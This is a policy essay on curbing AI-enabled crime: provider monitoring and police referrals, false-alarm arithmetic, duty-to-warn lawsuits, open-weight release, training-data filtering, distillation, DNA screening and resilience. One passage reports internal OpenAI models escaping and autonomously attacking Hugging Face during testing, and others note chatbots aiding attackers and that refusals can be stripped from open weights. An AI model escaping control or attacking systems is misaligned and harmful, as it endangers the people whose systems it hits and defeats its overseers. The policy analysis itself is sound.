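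Trained staff then review the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They dismiss the case, act on it, or pass it to investigators. OpenAI doesn't say how many reviewers it has or how long they spend on a case. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up, and a former reviewer who felt the job was like reading people's diaries.

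A provider can ban a user who has broken its rules. OpenAI says it also tries to find his other accounts and lets him appeal. In October 2026 it announced milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who keeps returning to the idea of hurting others, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not say how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had banned or paused. A banned user also learns that somebody has noticed him, and the provider can no longer see what he does next.

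A suspicious user may move to another provider. OpenAI said in February 2026 that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some people use different AI models for different parts of an operation. Each company may therefore see only a fragment of a plan. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not say how often or whether it passes on names.

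Companies cooperate more closely against child abuse. Through the Lantern programme, they exchange signals about accounts that have broken their child-safety rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* cites the programme as evidence that such work needs many organisations. A similar exchange about violent users would make bans harder to escape, but it would also spread mistakes. A crime novelist wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every leading model without learning why. Companies would run much less of this risk if they shared descriptions of users' methods rather than users' names.

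The last stage is referral to the police. OpenAI notifies them when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any of this information.

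One of OpenAI's own examples is a case in Brazil, where police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. A court could still find that the referral saved a child's life. But the man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received only the man's messages. Including the chatbot's replies may greatly change how a threat reads.

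Outsiders can't easily check how AI companies monitor and report users. They can test whether models refuse harmful requests. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots, and eight helped a would-be attacker in more than half of their responses. Testing whether a company would call the police is much harder, because a convincing fake threat could send armed officers to somebody's door.

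### Why most flags are wrong

Filters interrupt legitimate scientists, and monitoring similarly flags harmless users. Because dangerous users are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a service's billion users are dangerous, or one in a million. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them finds 990. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags about a million harmless people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

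Spending ten minutes on each flag would take reviewers about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for 100 people. The provider can save most of that labour by first checking for repeated signals, such as a user returning to the same plan for weeks. This second check will repeat some of the first check's mistakes, since a novelist who triggers one will probably trigger the other. If its mistakes were just as rare as the first check's but independent of them, only about 1,000 harmless people would still be flagged. The table assumes that the second check keeps 99 per cent of the dangerous people and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and that human reviewers then keep 80 per cent of the remaining dangerous people and 1 per cent of the remaining harmless ones.

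| After this stage | Dangerous people still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Check for repeated signals | 980 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Human review | 784 | 1,000 | 44% |

Together, the three stages turn a nearly useless list into one that police could work through. But they miss 216 of the 1,000 dangerous people, most of them because a reviewer read the conversation and decided it was harmless. Waiting for repeated signals also gives an attacker time to act.

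How sure a provider needs to be about a flag depends on what it plans to do in response. A wrong flag that only makes the model more cautious does the user little harm, so one correct flag in a thousand may be acceptable. The same error rate would be intolerable if each flag led to a police visit.

Monitoring should work better against common crimes than rare ones. If one user in 10,000 were a fraudster, the same detector would flag 99,000 fraudsters along with its million false alarms, so about 9 per cent of its flags would be right before any human review. Fraudsters and hackers also act repeatedly, which gives the provider more evidence than it would get from a lone attacker, who may ask a few questions on a single occasion.

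### The experience of banks

Banks have decades of experience monitoring customers and reporting suspicious activity. In many countries they must report transactions they suspect involve crime, usually to a specialised government office that analyses the reports and passes some on to investigators. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

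Few of these reports lead to prompt action. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 American banks in 2018. The year before, the banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of reports. If that rate applied to all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10 per cent of the reports they received.

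The banks wanted lighter duties, and the follow-up rate understates the reports' value. Investigators also search old reports when a name comes up later, and a single report can connect two cases. But the law's incentives partly explain the volume. A bank risks a large fine if it misses a money launderer, while American law protects it from being sued over a report that turns out to be unnecessary, so it files when in doubt.

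AI companies would probably behave the same way under a similar law. They would also have worse evidence, because a bank knows that money moved, while a chatbot company often knows only that somebody wrote something disturbing. A specialised office like the one in the banking system would still be useful, because it could compare reports from several AI companies and discard the weak ones before they reached local police.

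Child-abuse reporting already works somewhat like this. US law requires online providers to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, but doesn't require them to search for it. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, several hundred times its recent rate of referrals over violence. Much of this difference arises because an abusive image is itself illegal and software can recognise a known one almost with certainty, while a violent fantasy is usually legal and may not reflect any intent to act.

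### An account that OpenAI had already flagged

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to the Canadian government that software had detected the account and human reviewers had examined it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before contacting the police.

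The Wall Street Journal analysed more than 28,000 exchanges between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT, at least 39 of which described an imagined mass shooting. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to call the police, and some wanted to, according to 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's investigation. Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they thought the conversations were fantasy and partly to protect her privacy.

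Two days after the ban, she returned through another account she already had and continued similar conversations for months. OpenAI connected the two accounts only after the police released her name. By the company's count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI cites these numbers in the model's defence, but they also show how many warning signs the accounts produced.

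OpenAI says it had already loosened its referral criteria before the shooting, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new rules it would have referred the banned account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm that the company would apply the new standard to past cases, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police.

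Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have saved the victims. Police could have interviewed Van Rootselaar, a teenager, and checked whether she had access to guns. Or they might have left after she said she was writing fiction.

### When a provider has to warn

American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The main exception relevant here comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about a patient who told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose a duty of this kind and 17 that permit a warning without requiring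 it.

Lior would extend a narrow version of the duty to warn to AI companies. She thinks the duty fits a chatbot company more easily than a therapist, who has to break a much stronger promise of confidentiality to warn a victim. She also notes that even trained clinicians predict violence badly, and that a user who talks about killing may not name a victim. In the original case, the clinicians did alert campus police, who questioned the man and let him go.

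The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits will test the idea. In September, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported 30 new suits over the shooting. British Columbia also sued later that month (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Some suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled a recommendation to tell the police, but the company denies this (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

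On 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the cases. It argued that it has no duty like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a readily identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). If courts limit the duty to threats against identifiable people, it will rarely cover an attack on a crowd, where the attacker may not know who the victims will be. Some courts have applied *Tarasoff* more broadly and asked whether the harm was foreseeable. The plaintiffs can also point out that OpenAI's staff had read the conversations.

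The victims of the shooting at Florida State University have a harder case on this point. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people there and wounding six in April 2025. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on weapons and on where and when to find the most victims, according to Fortune (2026). The widow of one victim argues that OpenAI should have built the system to alert someone when police might need to investigate, PBS reports. She alleges that the company lacked a warning system, whereas in the Canadian case the system worked and people decided not to act on it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

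Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after the shooting and filed a separate civil suit in June 2026, as Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) describes. A federal judge sent the civil suit back to state court in September.

Repeated flags could matter in court as well as in detection, because a company will find it much harder to explain away many flags than one. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, the account was flagged 38 times for sensitive content in five weeks, yet Google never restricted it.

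Legislators have so far concentrated on duties other than reporting users to the police. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the requirements in American chatbot bills into six groups, including transparency, age checks and liability. Reporting to the police is not one of the six. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). That helps some people in danger, but it sends information to the user, not the authorities.

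Canada is considering a broader approach in Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, which would require chatbot companies to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, Global News reports. The companies would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds, and a new commission could inspect and fine them, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

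Critics fear that the bill would repeat the banks' experience. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties and heavy penalties would push companies to send false positives to the police. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* proposes a narrower duty that might avoid this, because it begins only after software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. That duty would have applied to Van Rootselaar's first account.

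However, a duty that depends on what a company has seen could give it a reason not to look, as with the export rules on knowingly helping a weapons programme, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. Legislators could remove that reason more reliably by requiring a basic level of monitoring, but this raises the strongest objection to the whole approach.

### The privacy case against scanning

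People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, legal troubles and worst thoughts. Routine scanning exposes all of these conversations to inspection to find very few criminals. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in Canada warns that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections", meaning the country's constitutional rights. It calls reporting a last resort that starts only when harm is close, and would rather have governments regulate how companies design their products.

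Governments can also obtain a company's records without a referral. Government requests to OpenAI for conversation content rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI handed over data for 62 of the 75. These requests went through legal process, and many presumably concerned real crimes, but the police can obtain only what a company has kept.

Compulsory scanning raises a further problem in the United States, where the Constitution limits searches by the government but not by a company inspecting its own service. If a law forced a company to search, a court could treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence from a trial, so a badly drafted law could help a guilty person go free.

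Supporters of scanning reply that software scanning a conversation is less intrusive than a policeman reading a diary, and that most people's conversations never reach a human. Lior suggests that companies could prevent their own staff from reading conversations unless a classifier flags them. This would protect users, but in the example above it would still expose a million harmless people if reviewers read every initial flag. Companies could reduce that number by scanning only for the most serious crimes and quickly deleting dismissed flags. Outside auditors could check how many innocent people's conversations reviewers had read.

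Secrecy about monitoring is harder to defend, because a company would not help criminals much by publishing how many accounts it flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, and what happened to its referrals. It could still keep the details of its detectors private. On michaelgeist.ca (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist proposed that legislation start by requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

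Too much reporting could also make the public less safe. A young man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot, which might persuade him to see a doctor. If he expects it to report him to the police, he may tell nobody, or move to a downloaded model that no one monitors.

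## Open-weight models and controls outside the model

Vetting, monitoring and bans stop working once a model's weights are public, because users no longer have to send their requests to the provider's computers. If a safeguard turns out to be weak, the developer can't repair the copies people already have. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as "lost permanently" after release. Downloaded models still include their trained refusals, but users can remove them by altering the weights. The safeguards on the open models that AISI examined barely hindered its hacking tests.

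Cloud companies can still partly control who uses the largest open-weight models, because most people would have to rent the hardware to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.5 terabytes, so running it requires at least eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A cloud company can check its customers' identities and cut off a known offender, but it can't stop that person from running a smaller model on an ordinary computer.

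### How long the delay lasts

The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the best hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it still led the open models, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

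Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For hacking alone, AISI found that two leading open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

All these lags are measured from the hosted model's public release. The company may have had the same abilities in private for some time before that, so the full delay may be longer. A general score can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests the British and American governments ran in July, put it significantly below the latest hosted models at hacking.

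### What developers can do before release

A developer can't recall weights once it has published them, so it has to deal with their dangers beforehand. One option is to offer the model as a hosted service first. Moonshot did this with both Kimi models, and the two governments tested K3 during the interval. But Moonshot allowed only 11 or 12 days each time, which is long enough for some tests but too short to learn how criminals would use the model.

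Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Moonshot did this for K3.1 Pro, taking out data related to cyberattacks while keeping general programming skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3 per cent for the earlier K3. The filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of hacking is programming, and a developer can't remove programming skill from a model it sells to programmers.

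The filtering did change the model's rank. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count, but the released version did not. Moonshot can fairly say that its release added little to what criminals could already download. But every developer can compare itself with the latest rival in this way while the whole field becomes more dangerous.

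Filtering looks more promising in biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from language models' training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. It did not make the models worse at unrelated subjects, and they withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the missing subject as models with earlier safeguards. However, they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. They were also tiny by current standards, with less than one four-hundredth of K3.1 Pro's parameters.

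Specialised biological models also matter here because developers usually publish their weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. Performance fell on viral proteins and hardly changed on others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. But further training restored the lost ability for less than $100 of computing, even in the largest model they tested.

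That result assumes that the person doing the retraining has the missing data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) therefore proposes restricting access to some biological data. Scientists would need approval to see a narrow class of new data that could give AI models dangerous abilities, but most biological data would stay open. The restrictions would not affect the large amount of data that is already public.

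Governments have done little to require any of these precautions. As of August, the White House's voluntary testing framework didn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. For open-weight models, the most important detail in such a law is whether publishing a file counts as exporting it, a question American courts also faced over encryption.

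### Distillation and theft

Capabilities also spread from companies that never publish their weights, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation legitimate in general, but allege that these companies broke American firms' terms of use to extract restricted capabilities and built their whole strategy around it.

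China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the United States should "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). It credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

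Chinese developers certainly use distillation, but it is less clear how much of their progress it explains. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

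Distillation matters for crime because several of the models it improves are free to download. But it can copy only the answers the stronger model gives. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that K3 did well on ordinary tests but badly at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would keep the answers out of any training set built on Claude. If so, the filters on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. The delay may be short, since K3.1 Pro did much better on Moonshot's own test three months later.

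The US agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. But an honest customer, such as a hospital that uses a model heavily, might trigger the detector and get slightly worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer whose account is blocked can at least appeal.

Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the complete model, possibly one that the company had decided not to release. Security has improved since 2024, when no AI company met RAND's standard for keeping out crime syndicates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are now at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale. Level 3 is enough to stop criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers.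 A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, so criminals would benefit mainly if that government leaked the model or shared it with a proxy.

### Why developers publish weights

Open-weight models have uses that hosted models can't easily serve. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone else, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with little commercial appeal. Safety researchers also need weights, because some experiments require access to a model's inner workings.

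Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $85 with an older Claude model, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Low prices help both a town council checking its old software and anyone who wants to attack it.

Supporters of open-weight models argue that they help defenders more than attackers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then revealed its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more.

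One good defence weakens the case for a general ban on open release, though it doesn't show that open release makes people safer on balance. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. People who want to prevent crime therefore have to plan for capable models that nobody supervises, which makes controls on the other things a criminal needs more important.

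### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that build it to order. Controls on these suppliers can block an order whether the customer got his ideas from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. They guard the stage where Anterola and colleagues think biological attackers are most likely to fail, which is getting the materials and working with them.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with a database of genetic sequences from dangerous organisms. They also check that the customer is real and has a plausible reason to want the order. Most orders match nothing and go through without delay. If an order matches, a specialist reviews it and may ask for evidence, such as proof that a laboratory has approval for the work. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities. Some laboratories own machines that make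 DNA, so the manufacturers of those machines have to vet buyers and build in similar checks.

Most of this screening is voluntary. Many large suppliers have screened orders since 2009 through an industry consortium that claims to represent about 80 per cent of the market. That figure overstates the protection, because a customer with something to hide can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

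The United States, the European Union and Britain all began 2026 without a general legal duty for suppliers to screen. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, soon after it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require suppliers to screen, whoever pays for the research. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024.

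Screening would still miss some threats even if the law required it. The databases and software have to be updated as AI tools for designing proteins improve. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that such tools could be used to get around screening, after first working with suppliers to fix most of the weakness. Screening also can't stop someone from taking a germ from a laboratory, which rules on laboratory staff have to address. Still, screening is a small burden compared with most controls on AI, because few customers order anything that resembles a dangerous organism.

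### Crimes without a physical chokepoint

A bomber needs ingredients, so limits on explosives precursors work in much the same way as DNA screening. Fraud, hacking, propaganda and attacks with knives or vehicles don't depend on materials that can practically be restricted, so the useful controls are those that protect victims and targets or interrupt payments.

#### Payments

Scammers have to get paid, so banks can interrupt a scam without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to tell customers whether the name they entered matches the account they are about to pay. British banks may hold a suspicious payment for an extra 72 hours, which gives the victim time to talk to someone else.

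Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost. Charging the recipient's bank may do the most good, because it gives that bank a reason to find the scammers among its own customers. But the rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency investment scams are among the costliest frauds. Payment checks also delay honest people, and they come too late for a victim who is determined to send the money.

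#### Software repair

Hackers need a flaw that the victim hasn't repaired. A published fix can reveal such a flaw, and AI has made slow repairs more dangerous because it can turn the fix into an attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that an open-weight model had done this with fixes for the Firefox browser before users received the update, a use that no provider could have blocked.

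Organisations can reduce their exposure by installing updates sooner. Suppose attackers need two days after a fix is published to exploit the flaw it repairs. An organisation that installs updates every 30 days will be exposed for about 13 days on average. If it installs them weekly, the average falls to less than two days. Automatic updates would reduce it further, but a hospital can't restart a scanner in the middle of an operation, and some old equipment no longer gets updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, will require manufacturers to provide security updates for the products they sell.

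#### Physical protection

A steel post can protect people from a simple terrorist attack. New Orleans was replacing the street's barriers when the truck attack happened, and working barriers might have mattered more than anything an AI company could have done.

In April 2025 Britain passed a law, named after a victim of the Manchester bombing, that will require venues expecting 200 people or more to plan for an attack. Venues expecting 800 or more will also have to take reasonable steps to make an attack harder. Such measures help most where crowds gather predictably, but they can't cover every street, and an attacker may choose a less protected target instead.

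### Preparing for an outbreak

If every earlier control fails, public health services can still limit the damage from a biological attack. The preparations, which also help against natural diseases, include testing sewage for unfamiliar germs, storing good masks, cleaning indoor air and developing vaccines faster. Britain was the first country to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Governments and vaccine developers now aim to reduce that time to 100 days.

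Even 100 days would be too long to wait for a vaccine without other measures. Suppose health officials notice a new disease when 1,000 people have caught it, and the number of infections doubles every week. After 100 days, about 20 million people would have caught it. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling time to two weeks, about 140,000 would have. Earlier detection would help less. If officials noticed the weekly-doubling outbreak at 50 cases instead of 1,000, about a million people would still be infected. Preparations therefore have to include ways to slow the disease until a vaccine is ready, and governments have to buy the equipment before they need it.

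### Resilience or non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think defences of this kind should be the main aim of policy. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) contrasts these defences with non-proliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They use *resilience* to mean society's capacity to prevent harm from spreading and to recover from it, whoever has the technology.

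They object first that non-proliferation would be almost impossible to enforce. The knowledge needed to build AI models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so one uncooperative developer can undo the efforts of all the others. They also think non-proliferation makes society brittle. If only a few companies may build powerful models, everyone depends on them, and a single flaw or leak can do enormous damage. A country that had relied on keeping dangerous AI scarce would have weak defences once it was no longer scarce.

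Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse, since the same persuasive email could be marketing or fraud. An email provider that sees the message go to thousands of strangers can judge better, as can a bank that sees the payments arrive. Their argument is convincing for fraud, where model refusals have achieved little.

This argument is less persuasive when harm spreads faster than defenders can respond. Amodei argues that biology favours the attacker, because a disease spreads by itself while detection, treatment and vaccination take organised effort across whole populations. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI makes a similar point about hacking. He thinks Delangue overstates the case for open models, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't update its defences that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer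 that restricting access to models won't modernise the hospital either. But it could give the hospital more time, and preventing a disease that kills millions is much better than recovering from it.

In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued that non-proliferation is the wrong goal for dealing with AI misuse, but that the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread is valuable. She calls this delay an *adaptation buffer* and wants governments to use it to prepare.

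That works only if the defence takes less time than the buffer, which is now roughly four months. A software company can repair a browser and deliver the update well within that time. A hospital may need years to replace its old equipment, and the United States has spent more than two years on DNA screening without settling who must do it. For slow defences like these, governments have to start before a dangerous ability appears in a hosted model, or persuade developers to hold back the weights of the few models whose abilities society isn't ready for.
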